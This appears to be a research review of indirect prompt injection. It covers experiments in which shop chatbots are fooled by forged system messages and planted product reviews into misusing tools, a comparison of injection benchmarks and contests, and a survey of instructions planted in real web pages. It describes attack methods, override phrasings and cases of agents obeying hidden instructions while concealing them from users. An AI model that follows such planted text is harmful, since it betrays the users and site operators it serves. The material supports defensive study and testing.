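| Misuse the notification tool | Basic | 30% | 4% | 2% |
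| | Hardened | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| | Hardened, no coding | 60% | 36% | 2% |

The attacker's instructions were the same in each row, so the differences between columns come from the message's role. The instructions almost never worked on these models when sent as ordinary user messages, but they worked in 24% to 98% of attempts when sent as false system messages.

Hardening the system prompt helped against requests for code, particularly when the prompt banned coding by name, but it did not stop false messages from extracting the system prompt. With either hardened prompt, only one of 440 attempts at either task across all 11 models succeeded when the attacker could send only ordinary user messages. With the basic prompt, such messages had extracted the system prompt 28% of the time. A plugin that protected the conversation history and supplied a hardened system prompt would therefore have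 stopped nearly all the team's attempts at these two tasks.

The notification tool was a different matter. The next table compares providers, leaving out false system messages because only OpenAI's models accepted them.

| Misuse of the notification tool | OpenAI (5 models) | Anthropic (3 models) | Google (3 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message, basic prompt | 2% | 33% | 100% |
| User message, hardened prompt | 0% | 40% | 100% |
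| User message, hardened, no coding | 2% | 33% | 100% |
| False assistant message, basic prompt | 4% | 73% | 97% |
| False assistant message, hardened prompt | 34% | 90% | 100% |
| False assistant message, hardened, no coding | 36% | 100% | 100% |

On Google's models, a visitor could misuse the tool every time with an ordinary message, so a plugin that protected the conversation history would not have prevented this. Almost all of Anthropic's failures with ordinary messages came from one small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, which failed in all 30 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed with ordinary messages but failed in all 30 attempts with a false assistant message. The paper's text gives a success rate of 20% to 100% for ordinary messages, depending on the provider, but this does not match its own results for OpenAI.

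Hardened system prompts did not reliably protect the tool, and the attack sometimes worked better with them. When attacked with a false system message, GPT-4o never misused the tool under the basic prompt but misused it in all ten runs under each hardened prompt. A likely reason is that the hardened prompts told the chatbot to avoid unrelated tasks, and sending notifications was part of its job. Kaya and colleagues conclude that a system prompt's robustness is largely separate from that of a tool's instructions.

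This attack could have affected few live chatbots at the time. In April 2025 the team found tools switched on in 144 of P1's chatbots, about 2% of the sites using the plugin, and only 10 of those had the notification tool. But P1 had introduced tools only two months earlier, so the number was probably growing. Another 42 had tools that their developers had built, for example to look up orders. These could be more valuable to an attacker, but the researchers could not test them without risking unwanted actions on real sites.

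### Results for the stored route

For the stored route, the attacker posted a comment about a bottle in the simulated shop, and an innocent customer later asked about that bottle. The researchers worded the comment so that retrieval would select it. The results therefore measure how often a chatbot obeyed a planted comment already in its context. The rate across all questions about the bottle would be lower, because retrieval would not always select the comment.

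The team tried five ways of inserting retrieved text, based on the plugins it examined. A plugin can add the text to the end of the system prompt or place it in a separate system, assistant, user or tool message. It can also enclose the text in tags to mark it as data. The table gives the average success rate across the models.

| Where the retrieved text went | Basic prompt, unmarked | Hardened prompt, unmarked | Hardened prompt, marked as data |
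|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41% | 35% | 30% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI only) | 38% | 24% | 2% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% | 21% |
| User message | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Tool message | 13% | 6% | 9% |

Placing the text in the tool role was safest in nearly every setting, as the instruction hierarchy would predict. Appending it to the system prompt was among the least safe options. Two of the most widely used plugins appear to do this. The team confirmed it for one and considered it likely for the other, P1.

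The comment's location mattered most for some of the more capable models. With the basic prompt and unmarked text, Claude Sonnet 4 promoted the rival in nine of ten runs when the comment was at the end of the system prompt, but in only one of ten when it was in a tool message. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in all ten runs with the comment in the system prompt and in none with it in a tool message. Three smaller models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, never obeyed a comment at the end of the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the better a model is at following system instructions, the more readily it follows instructions planted among them.

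The researchers describe marking the text as moderately protective and recommend it for all plugins, but their averages support this only for OpenAI's models. With marking, the average attack success rate across all settings fell from about 22% to 11% on OpenAI's models, barely changed from 8% on Anthropic's, and rose from 43% to 53% on Google's. These results give a shop that uses Gemini no reason to expect a benefit.

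In the safest arrangement, with a hardened prompt and retrieved text in a tool message, the attack still succeeded in about 5% to 10% of runs on average. All of these successes were against three of the 11 models: GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a hardened prompt and marked text, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions in the planted comment in seven of ten runs. A shop uses one model at a time, so its risk could be close to zero or well above half, depending on the model.

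These experiments don't show whether the direct or the stored route is more dangerous, because the tasks were different. Promoting the rival required both a web search and links in the reply, while misusing the notification tool required a single action. The stored test also excluded an easier goal, getting the chatbot to recommend a rival without using any tool. In both sets of results, the same text usually did less harm when the plugin gave it the role it should have had.

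### Proposed defences

A plugin can reliably block false histories by storing the conversation on its own server, or by attaching a digital signature to each genuine message and rejecting any message without one. Visitors cannot forge the signature because it depends on a secret that never leaves the server. The team also suggests using a provider's storage, such as OpenAI's Threads feature, but that advice is now out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 August 2026 as the removal date for the Assistants API, which included Threads, and directs developers to newer interfaces. With any of these measures in place, visitors can still attack through ordinary messages, which were enough to misuse the notification tool on Google's models.

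For the stored route, the team built UGCBuster, a program that finds user-generated content on a page before the crawled text enters the knowledge base. Websites usually keep reviews in their own section of a page's code. UGCBuster groups the page's text by its position in that code, then uses a language model to look for signs such as usernames, dates and question-and-answer threads. It flags sections that probably contain users' text, and the developer can exclude them, check them by hand or give them stricter formatting.

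The researchers tested UGCBuster on three pages from each of ten real online shops. It found the right sections every time, with one false alarm. Scanning cost about $0.05 per page, so the simulated shop's 35 pages would cost about $1.75. The test used ordinary reviews, so it did not measure whether the program could find a review whose author was trying to avoid detection.

To protect tools, the researchers had a language model rewrite each tool's instructions so that the chatbot was told to ignore any text that tried to trigger the tool or change its settings. The new instructions also limited the notification tool to the channel and topics that the developer had chosen. When the researchers repeated their experiments, attack success rates fell by 40% to 75%. This is a relative reduction, so an attack that had always worked would still work in 25% to 60% of attempts. The plugin's own code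 could also enforce the limit by rejecting any other channel, which would not depend on the model.

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted that it remained unclear how secure both defences were against strong adaptive attacks. The team had tested the rewritten instructions against its existing attacks, without adapting those attacks to the change.

### How the plugin makers responded

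In October 2024 the researchers told the makers of all eight affected plugins about the false histories. Four replied within three days. By December, P1 had moved the conversation history to its servers and adopted hardened system prompts that ban coding. P1 ran on about half the affected sites, so its repair protected more of them than a repair to any other single plugin could have. The 56% success rate on live chatbots presumably dates from before the repair and no longer describes P1.

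The maker of the most widely used WordPress plugin acknowledged the fault but did not remove it, because some of the plugin's features rely on changing earlier messages. The maker called the problem "a delicate balance" and made the plugin log a warning when a false message appears. The other six plugins still had the fault when the team wrote its paper. These seven plugins were on about 5,700 sites, based on the April 2025 counts.

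The team also told P1 and the developers of the WordPress plugin about the risk from stored reviews, but neither took action, possibly because the remedy is less obvious. Moving a conversation history to a server doesn't make the chatbot worse for visitors, whereas removing reviews makes a shop's chatbot less informative. But putting retrieved text in a tool message would have kept the reviews available, and it was the safest option in the team's experiments.

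### How far the results apply now

All the live tests used one plugin, P1, which was the most popular, offered rewards for reporting security faults and was easy to test automatically. Its users may not be typical, however. The results for 300 system prompts and 100 shops are therefore weak evidence of how often the same attacks would have worked through the other 16 plugins. The team did inspect the software of all 17 plugins.

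The researchers kept the attack wording simple because they wanted to compare settings, not find the strongest attack. In a smaller trial of other published wordings, blunt instructions in stored text were sometimes about four times as effective as the wording in the main experiments. The 5% to 10% in the safest arrangement is therefore not an upper limit. The attacks were also in English, while the sites used 93 languages. The researchers note that models tend to resist malicious requests less well in languages with little training data.

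Other researchers can no longer repeat the Claude tests through Anthropic's API. *Model deprecations* shows that Anthropic has retired all three Claude models in the experiment, the last of them, Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 June 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller version of each on 14 January 2027. The study does not appear in the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Accepted Artifacts* (2026), which lists papers whose public code or data the conference has checked, but researchers can rebuild the simulated shop from the paper's description.

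Newer models may resist these attacks better, especially when text arrives under the correct role. This may not hold for text at the end of a system prompt, where several of the more capable models in this experiment did worse than the smaller ones. Improving the model would not fix a plugin that labels a stranger's review as the shop's own instructions.

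## How do the benchmarks for planted instructions differ?

The simulated bottle shop was built around one kind of chatbot, but most published figures on planted instructions come from benchmarks. The earliest benchmarks gave a model a single document containing an extra instruction. Later ones simulate whole services in which the model reads pages, changes records and sends messages. Their results depend on where the testers planted the text, how much the attacker could write, what the user had asked for and what counted as success. It also matters whether the testers checked that the model still completed the user's task.

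### One document, one reply

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) introduced the BIPIA benchmark in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. They inserted an instruction at the beginning, middle or end of emails, news articles, tables and programming questions. The user's request was ordinary, such as a question about the email or a summary of the article. BIPIA has five tasks and 250 attacker instructions, half of them reserved for training defences. The other half produce 86,250 test prompts.

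An attack succeeded if the reply followed the planted instruction, for example by recommending a fake antivirus program. The models had no tools, so they could do harm only through what they wrote. The attack score doesn't measure whether the model answered the user's question, although the researchers measured ordinary performance separately when they tested defences.

All 25 models followed some of the instructions. The average attack success rate was 11.8%, but GPT-4 reached 31.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.2%. Models that people rated more highly on a public comparison site tended to have higher attack success rates (correlation 0.64). Yi and colleagues suggest that a better grasp of language makes a model more likely to follow instructions wherever they appear. A weak model may also have a low rate because it cannot do what the attacker wants. Instructions at the end of a document worked best.

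*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, March 2024) applied the test to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. It pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. In one case, a user of a health app asks whether a dentist has good reviews. The app returns a review whose text is an instruction to book an appointment, and the attack succeeds if the model calls the booking tool. About half of the attacker instructions need two steps, one to fetch private data and one to send it.

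An agent built on GPT-4 followed planted instructions in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers added a stock phrase demanding obedience. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools followed them in only about 7% of cases, with or without the phrase. The way developers connect a model to its tools can therefore matter more than the model's name. Attacks also worked better in fields that, like reviews, accept free text (such as the body of a social media post) than in narrow ones (such as the name of a calendar event).

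InjecAgent considerably simplifies how a model reads a review. The researchers wrote the tool's result in advance, so the model never had to find it. The planted review contains only the instruction, whereas a real attacker would probably surround it with remarks about the dentist. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test instructions surrounded by other text.

### AgentDojo and its simulated services

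Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave the agent something to work in. They simulated an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank, each with records that the agent's tools can read and change. They then paired every user task with every attacker task for the same service:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security tests.

A user might ask the agent to pay a bill or count the day's appointments. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email or a web page, with realistic content around it. When the agent stops, a program checks the records to see, for instance, whether money went to the attacker's account. The check uses a program rather than a language model because planted text that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as the judge.

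AgentDojo also made usefulness part of the result. It has three scores:

- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker.
- **Targeted attack success rate:** the share in which the attacker's goal is reached.

Like the access codes in Tensor Trust, the utility scores expose an agent that resists attacks only by doing nothing.

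The best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and most lost another 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 47.7% of tests when the planted text addressed both the model and the user by name. Using the wrong name for either cut the rate to about 23%. (The paper's introduction gives a rate below 25% for the best-performing agents, which cannot include GPT-4o.)

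The attack success rate also depended heavily on the service. In the team chat, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. One travel task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out personal information. That attack never succeeded, and the agent often did only one of the two. An overall AgentDojo score therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose.

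AgentDojo is still widely used. It has grown to more than 900 task combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) covers several types of attack and defence across many scenarios, and planted text in tool results is only one part of it. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, ran that part on two small IBM models with conventional training. The 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model followed the planted instruction 99.2% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter one 52.8%.

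### WASP limits the attacker to posts and comments

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, objected that earlier tests often gave the attacker too much power. Some let the attacker redesign a web page or add pop-ups, but someone who controls a shop's checkout page can steal card numbers without fooling any chatbot. They also objected that Agent Security Bench often assumes the attacker knows the user's information and prompts, and that a hijacked agent in InjecAgent could not carry out the attacker's goals.

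The Meta team ran working copies of two sites on its own servers: GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and a Reddit-style forum. Like an ordinary account holder, the attacker can only open an issue on GitLab, write a post on the forum, or comment on either site. The attacker cannot change the layout, edit anyone else's comments, or see inside the agent.

The user's requests are simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue or commenting on a post. The 21 attacker goals are more serious and include deleting the user's project, changing the account's email address and sending a phishing message. Combining each goal with two user requests and two formats for the planted text gives 84 tests.

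WASP has separate scores for starting the attacker's task and finishing it. The task counts as started if a language model (GPT-4o) classifies the agent's actions as turning away from the user's request. It counts as finished only if a program finds the attacker's intended result on the site. A third score records whether the agent completed the user's request. The table gives results for runs with no added warning in the system prompt.

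| Model and what it saw | Started the attacker's task | Finished it | Completed the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, page as text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, page as text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| OpenAI o1, page as tool results | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

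In the version of the paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". Even o1, the most easily diverted model, finished only 14 of the 72 attacks it started. In GPT-4o's runs, the team found that the agent sometimes returned to the user's request and sometimes got lost, clicking on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. The agents were poor at using these sites in general. On a set of harder tasks with no attack, o1 completed 21% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2%.

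The low finishing rates are therefore a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026, which can complete much longer tasks. The starting rates are more worrying, although they rely on a language model's judgement. A WASP figure is ambiguous unless the rate is named, since "up to 86%" (starting) and "up to 17%" (finishing) describe the same model in the same runs.

Scoring only whether an attack diverts the agent can make the less dangerous format look more dangerous. The team put some instructions in plain text and others in a link. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, links diverted the agent in 81.0% of tests and plain text in 26.2%, but none of the link attacks finished, compared with 7.1% of the plain-text ones.

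The main results are also for an attacker who knows what the user will ask, which somebody who leaves a comment on a public page usually doesn't. The team compared attacks with and without this knowledge, using a system prompt that warned against planted instructions in both cases. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started 32.1% of the attacks, down from 50.0%, and finished none, down from 3.6%. GPT-4o started 7.1%, down from 22.6%, and finished 1.2% in both cases.

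The o1 agent's result is hard to reconcile with the bottle-shop experiment, in which retrieved text did least harm in the tool role. The agent received every web page in that role and was still diverted more often than any other. GPT-4o mini also began following planted instructions more often when its pages arrived as tool results (53.6%) than when they did not (34.5%). The message role may not explain that difference, because the team had to change the software around the model to make the comparison, and GPT-4o mini also became much worse at the user's own task, completing 29.8% instead of 75.0%.

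### INFUSE and long computing jobs

In WASP, users asked for a click or a comment. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 40 much longer jobs, such as finding a fault in a program or setting up a server. The agent works by typing commands on an isolated computer. The researchers planted text in files, file names, settings, archives and the output of commands. Their 56 attack scenarios cover five kinds of harm, including stealing passwords and keys, corrupting data and creating unauthorised administrator accounts.

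The researchers tested 19 models in 41,824 runs under attack, 26,220 of them without added defences. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, and a program checked for traces such as an altered file. Both also scored the agent's work on the user's task, with and without an attack. On average, the judge counted 19.6% of the undefended runs as compromised, and the program counted 15.4%.

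These two figures can't be read as starting and finishing rates like WASP's, though they look similar. For GPT-5.4, the program found traces of the attack in 19.6% of runs while the judge counted only 12.6% as compromised, so one group does not contain the other. People who checked a sample found that the judge, GPT-4o mini, tended to miss compromised runs, so the 19.6% average may be too low.

More capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack. By the judge's count, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. In the Llama and Gemma families the larger of two models did better, while among the Qwen models the smallest and newest did best. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.28). This test therefore did not reproduce BIPIA's finding that more capable models are easier to attack. Claude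 Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but the researchers warn against crediting the model for this because a spending limit cut its runs short.

GPT-5's failures would be hard for a user to notice. It often mistook a planted instruction for a necessary step and carried it out along with the user's task. The judge found that it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, about the same as the 92.5% without an attack. In WASP, hijacked agents often completed neither the attacker's task nor the user's. A capable agent can complete both, so a user's satisfaction with the result is not evidence that the attack failed.

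No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the planted text, missed it, or been unable to carry out its instructions. A tester who searched the logs for refusals would therefore learn very little about which models resist attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two classifiers that developers use to spot harmful chat messages. On a selection of tasks where attacks worked especially well, 58.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence and about 44% with either classifier. A classifier trained on abusive or dangerous chat may not flag an instruction to copy a file to another server. A plain warning in the agent's own instructions reduced the success rate to 14.3%, but it made some models less useful.

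The software around the model mattered here too. The researchers repeated 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably have happened in the original software too, because the researchers had picked combinations that worked once and a model does not always behave the same way twice. Even so, an INFUSE score describes a model running in one particular piece of software.

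### A planted page and the real ChatGPT

Copies of sites and computers are safe to attack, but they leave out whatever a provider adds to its own chat page. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, posted May 2026) tested ChatGPT itself. The user asks the chatbot to summarise a web page that the attacker controls. The researchers compared a new way of wording the planted instruction with an older one, both in Korean. With ChatGPT 5.3, the new wording worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%) and the older one in 4 of 136 (3%).

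In a separate demonstration with ChatGPT 5.2, a made-up birthday stored in the chatbot's memory reached the researchers' own server. This shows that private data can leak this way, but not how often. The 72% is the rate at which the chatbot followed a planted instruction, not the rate of data theft.

The gap between 72% and 3% shows how a fixed benchmark can overstate robustness. A test with only the older wording would have made the same chatbot look nearly immune. But the new wording requires the attacker to predict roughly what the user will ask, which is easy for a page that people want summarised and harder for a product review. The researchers did not score the quality of the summaries.

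### What human attackers add

Public contests pay people to find wordings that a benchmark's designers did not think of. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each of the 839 participants played someone emailing a user whose inbox has an AI assistant. The user then asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about a particular topic. To win, participants had to write an email that got into the assistant's context, passed a defence, and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address.

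Participants could not see the assistant's replies, but they learned which conditions each attempt had met. The organisers also told them how the defences worked. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened those defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so participants had to find new ones.

The contest drew 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different texts. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) later worked out how far the submissions got.

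| Share of submissions | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| Email passed the defence | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Assistant called the sending tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Every condition met | 0.81% | 0.34% |

Retrieval was hardly an obstacle, because some levels guaranteed it and in the others the participants knew the search topic. The main difficulty was writing an email that would both make the model call the tool and evade the defence. Across both phases, about 10% of submissions made the assistant call the tool, but the defences caught roughly five in six of these, so only about 1.7% of all submissions succeeded undetected. Wording forceful enough to influence the model was apparently also easier to detect.

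Many benchmarks contain only 100 to 1,000 attacks written from a few templates, and a developer can train a model or filter to recognise the templates. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist planted instructions. Attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time in earlier benchmarks and 32% of the time with the contest emails. GPT-5 mini's rate was 47%. The replay presumably favoured emails that had already worked, so these rates don't measure how often a random attempt succeeds. They do show that the contest produced attacks that the earlier tests had not prepared the models for.

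Many of the new attacks contained no obvious command. Some read like a colleague's request for a favour, and a filter that flagged all such emails would make an inbox unusable. A simple filter cut attack success on AgentDojo to 8%, while the contest's text filters recognised only 60% to 68% of attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of situations. Its contest had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In one, a user asks which emails are urgent, and a planted email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that looks normal to the user. A program checked most of the actions, and a language model judged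 whether the reply revealed the attack.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including first drafts. Overall, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The same number of successes equals 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants formally submitted for judging.

Dziemian and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they call them an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. They reason that participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, which is more than a real attacker would know. But an average over thousands of drafts by people of mixed ability can be far below the success rate of the best finished attack. Some attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

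Contests are also harder to compare than fixed tests. Participants choose where to spend their effort, and a few skilled ones account for much of the successful attacking. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't all attack a famous one. They also switched off extended reasoning for most models, so the success rates may not match those in everyday use.

The attacks collected in a contest soon become a fixed set too. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,679 successful attacks but published only a small part of it, to keep attackers from copying the rest. They also plan to repeat the contest every few months with new scenarios and models. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that two other large contests on indirect injection didn't test added defences. The organisers of one released no data, and the organisers of the other released only a weaker subset.

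### Which designs resemble a chatbot that reads reviews

| Design | Where the text is | What the attacker may write | What the user asked for | What counts as success | Is usefulness scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (2023) | One document | One instruction inside it | An answer or summary | The reply obeys | Separately, for defences |
| InjecAgent (2024) | One tool result | The whole of one field | A simple lookup | The agent calls the attacker's tools | Quality of replies only |
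| AgentDojo (2024) | Emails, files and pages in four simulated services | Text within ordinary content | An office, travel or banking task | The service's records show the attacker's result | Yes, with and without attack |
| WASP (2025) | Copies of two real sites | Posts, issues and comments | A reaction or comment | Starting and finishing, scored separately | Yes, under attack |
| INFUSE (2026) | An isolated computer | Text in files, settings and command output | A long computing job | A judge's verdict; physical traces | Yes, with and without attack |
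| Yang and colleagues (2026) | One live web page | The whole page | A summary | The chatbot obeys; in a demonstration, data leaks | No |
| LLMail-Inject (2024–25) | An inbox | One email | A summary or answer | The email is retrieved, undetected and obeyed exactly | No |
| Dziemian and colleagues (2026) | One email, file, page or tool result | A fixed part of it | A task with tools, code or a screen | Harmful action, usually with a reply that hides it | No |

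WASP's limits on the attacker are the closest to those of user-generated content, where a customer leaving a review can only post text. LLMail-Inject is the closest for retrieval, because in half of its levels the assistant has to find the planted text by searching. InjecAgent includes product reviews, but shoppers could easily tell its planted reviews from real ones.

The agents in WASP were logged in as the user and could delete a project, whereas the outdoor shop's chatbot mostly answers questions. For a review ending in "[instruction to mention a rival brand]", the right measure of success is whether the reply follows the planted instruction, as in BIPIA, the oldest and simplest of the designs. This scoring method is still useful to the shop, although BIPIA's published results are too old to be of much use.

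None of these benchmarks combines all these elements in a test for a shop. The simulated bottle shop came closer, but its chatbot was certain to retrieve the planted comment. A shop could adapt that design by putting the instruction at the end of an otherwise believable review, placing that review among the genuine ones, and leaving retrieval to the chatbot's own search. For each ordinary question about the bottle, the tester would record whether the reply named the rival and whether it still told the customer to wash the bottle by hand.

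## How often are instructions planted in real websites and services?

The researchers planted the instructions themselves in the benchmarks and the simulated bottle shop, so their results can't show how many a chatbot would meet on the real web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) and found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further searches raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Most of the instructions came from the sites' own operators, and fewer than 2% of those in the main sample came from comments or other contributions by ordinary users.

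### How the search worked

The main sample was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the same public archive that Kaya's team used to find chatbot plugins. Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard earlier instructions, and searched for all of them at once.

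Security tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked whether the text addressed a machine or only described such attacks to a reader. They kept 43% of the 27,860 matches from Common Crawl. They accepted every match in an HTTP header because such phrases have no ordinary use there. A server sends these headers ahead of a page, and browsers don't display them.

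The other 3,312 instructions came from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines and can find servers that no web page links to. The team searched these services only for pages containing the phrases, so there is no total to compare the results with. The paper's abstract attributes all 15,387 instructions to an analysis of 1.2 billion addresses, but only the Common Crawl figures can be used to calculate a rate.

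A few sentences and a few sites account for many of the planted instructions. When the researchers grouped instructions that differed by only a few words, 54 templates covered 95% of them. One template appeared 1,463 times on two hosts. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, half the hosts in the combined data, and nearly always once per host. Its counts almost match those of one unusual header field, so a single company or piece of software may well be responsible for it.

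### Who planted the instructions

The researchers worked out who had written each instruction in the Common Crawl sample.

| Who wrote the text | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 (63%) |
| Third parties with listings on the site, such as job adverts | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 (9%) |
| Users, in comments and other interactions | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 (28%) |

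An AI agent visiting these sites should not trust any of this text. But for a site's own chatbot, the operator is the trusted party, and the danger comes from saved listings and comments written by outsiders.

Users account for 1.8% of the instructions but 28% of the hosts, because a comment usually appears on one page, while an operator can add a header to every page of a site at once. More than half of the operators' instructions were in headers. Users' instructions are still rare, appearing on 81 hosts, or about one in 300,000 of those searched. However, many of the hosts searched presumably accept no comments, and Common Crawl has little content from social media or from pages that require a login.

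Few people, then, seem to be using a route that, as Kaya's team found, is already open at some shops.

### What the instructions ask for

The next table covers all three sources. An instruction can have more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Reply with random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
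| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | Include a fixed phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task |
| Improve somebody's reputation | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Many planted instructions are defensive. Some employers put a line in a job advert asking any AI model that writes an application to include a fixed phrase. A human applicant will ignore the line, so an application containing the phrase probably came from a bot. Other site operators tell the agent to visit a particular web address so that they can detect its visit. Some instructions are meant to protect data and forbid AI companies to train on copyrighted text or reuse people's profiles. Site owners can also use a standard file, robots.txt, to ask crawlers to keep out, but AI agents do not consistently respect it.

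Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but some of it seems defensive. One message in their collection demands random numbers and then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author is evidently trying to keep scrapers away. Operators wrote more than three-quarters of all the instructions in the combined data, so the number of attacks in the ordinary sense is probably far below 15,387.

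Instructions aimed at reputation are the closest match to a review that promotes a rival brand. There were 1,521 of them on 139 hosts, including 502 demands for a positive review and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Attempts to steal data appeared on only ten hosts.

Most planted instructions are also in places that someone leaving a product review could not reach, because a reviewer normally controls only the review's visible words. About 70% were in headers, comments in the page's code and other parts that browsers never display. Including text concealed by its size, colour or position, about 87% were hidden.

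The instructions tend to last. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages, and 65.8% of those copies already contained a planted instruction.

### How often models obeyed them

To test whether the instructions work, the researchers chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received four versions of every page, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked the replies by hand.

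| Version of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, the highest rate. Larger and closed models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% in that format. The paper's introduction compares the 8% with rates of 0.2% to 1.1% for versions that kept the page's structure, but those lower rates cover all 13 models. The fair comparison is with the plain-text rate for all 13, which is 3.9%.

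The researchers say models resist hidden instructions better in HTML than in plain text because code and structure show a model which text the page hides from people. In plain text, a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. They warn that some of the apparent resistance comes from failed runs, in which long pages exceeded what some models could process. But leaving out those runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so they don't account for most of the difference.

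The design may also make three of the four rates too low as measures of susceptibility. An instruction in a header appears only in the full server response, so if the sample included any of these, they were missing from the other three versions.

For a shop's chatbot, the plain-text rate is probably the most relevant, since the plugins' crawlers mostly copied a page's visible text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials across all four versions and pointed it out in about a quarter of them. In six trials, a model recognised the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

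These rates are for instructions that people happened to plant, many of them crude and some of them jokes. They do not measure how well the models would resist a skilled attacker, who could improve the wording as the researchers in the Korean test on ChatGPT did. The trials also involved only summaries, so they could not show whether an instruction would have affected an agent's later actions.

### What the keyword search missed

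A search for known phrases finds only instructions that use those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they could have missed instructions that were indirect, disguised, in images or in languages other than English. A site can also show an instruction only to AI agents and serve a page without it to all other visitors, including Common Crawl's crawler.

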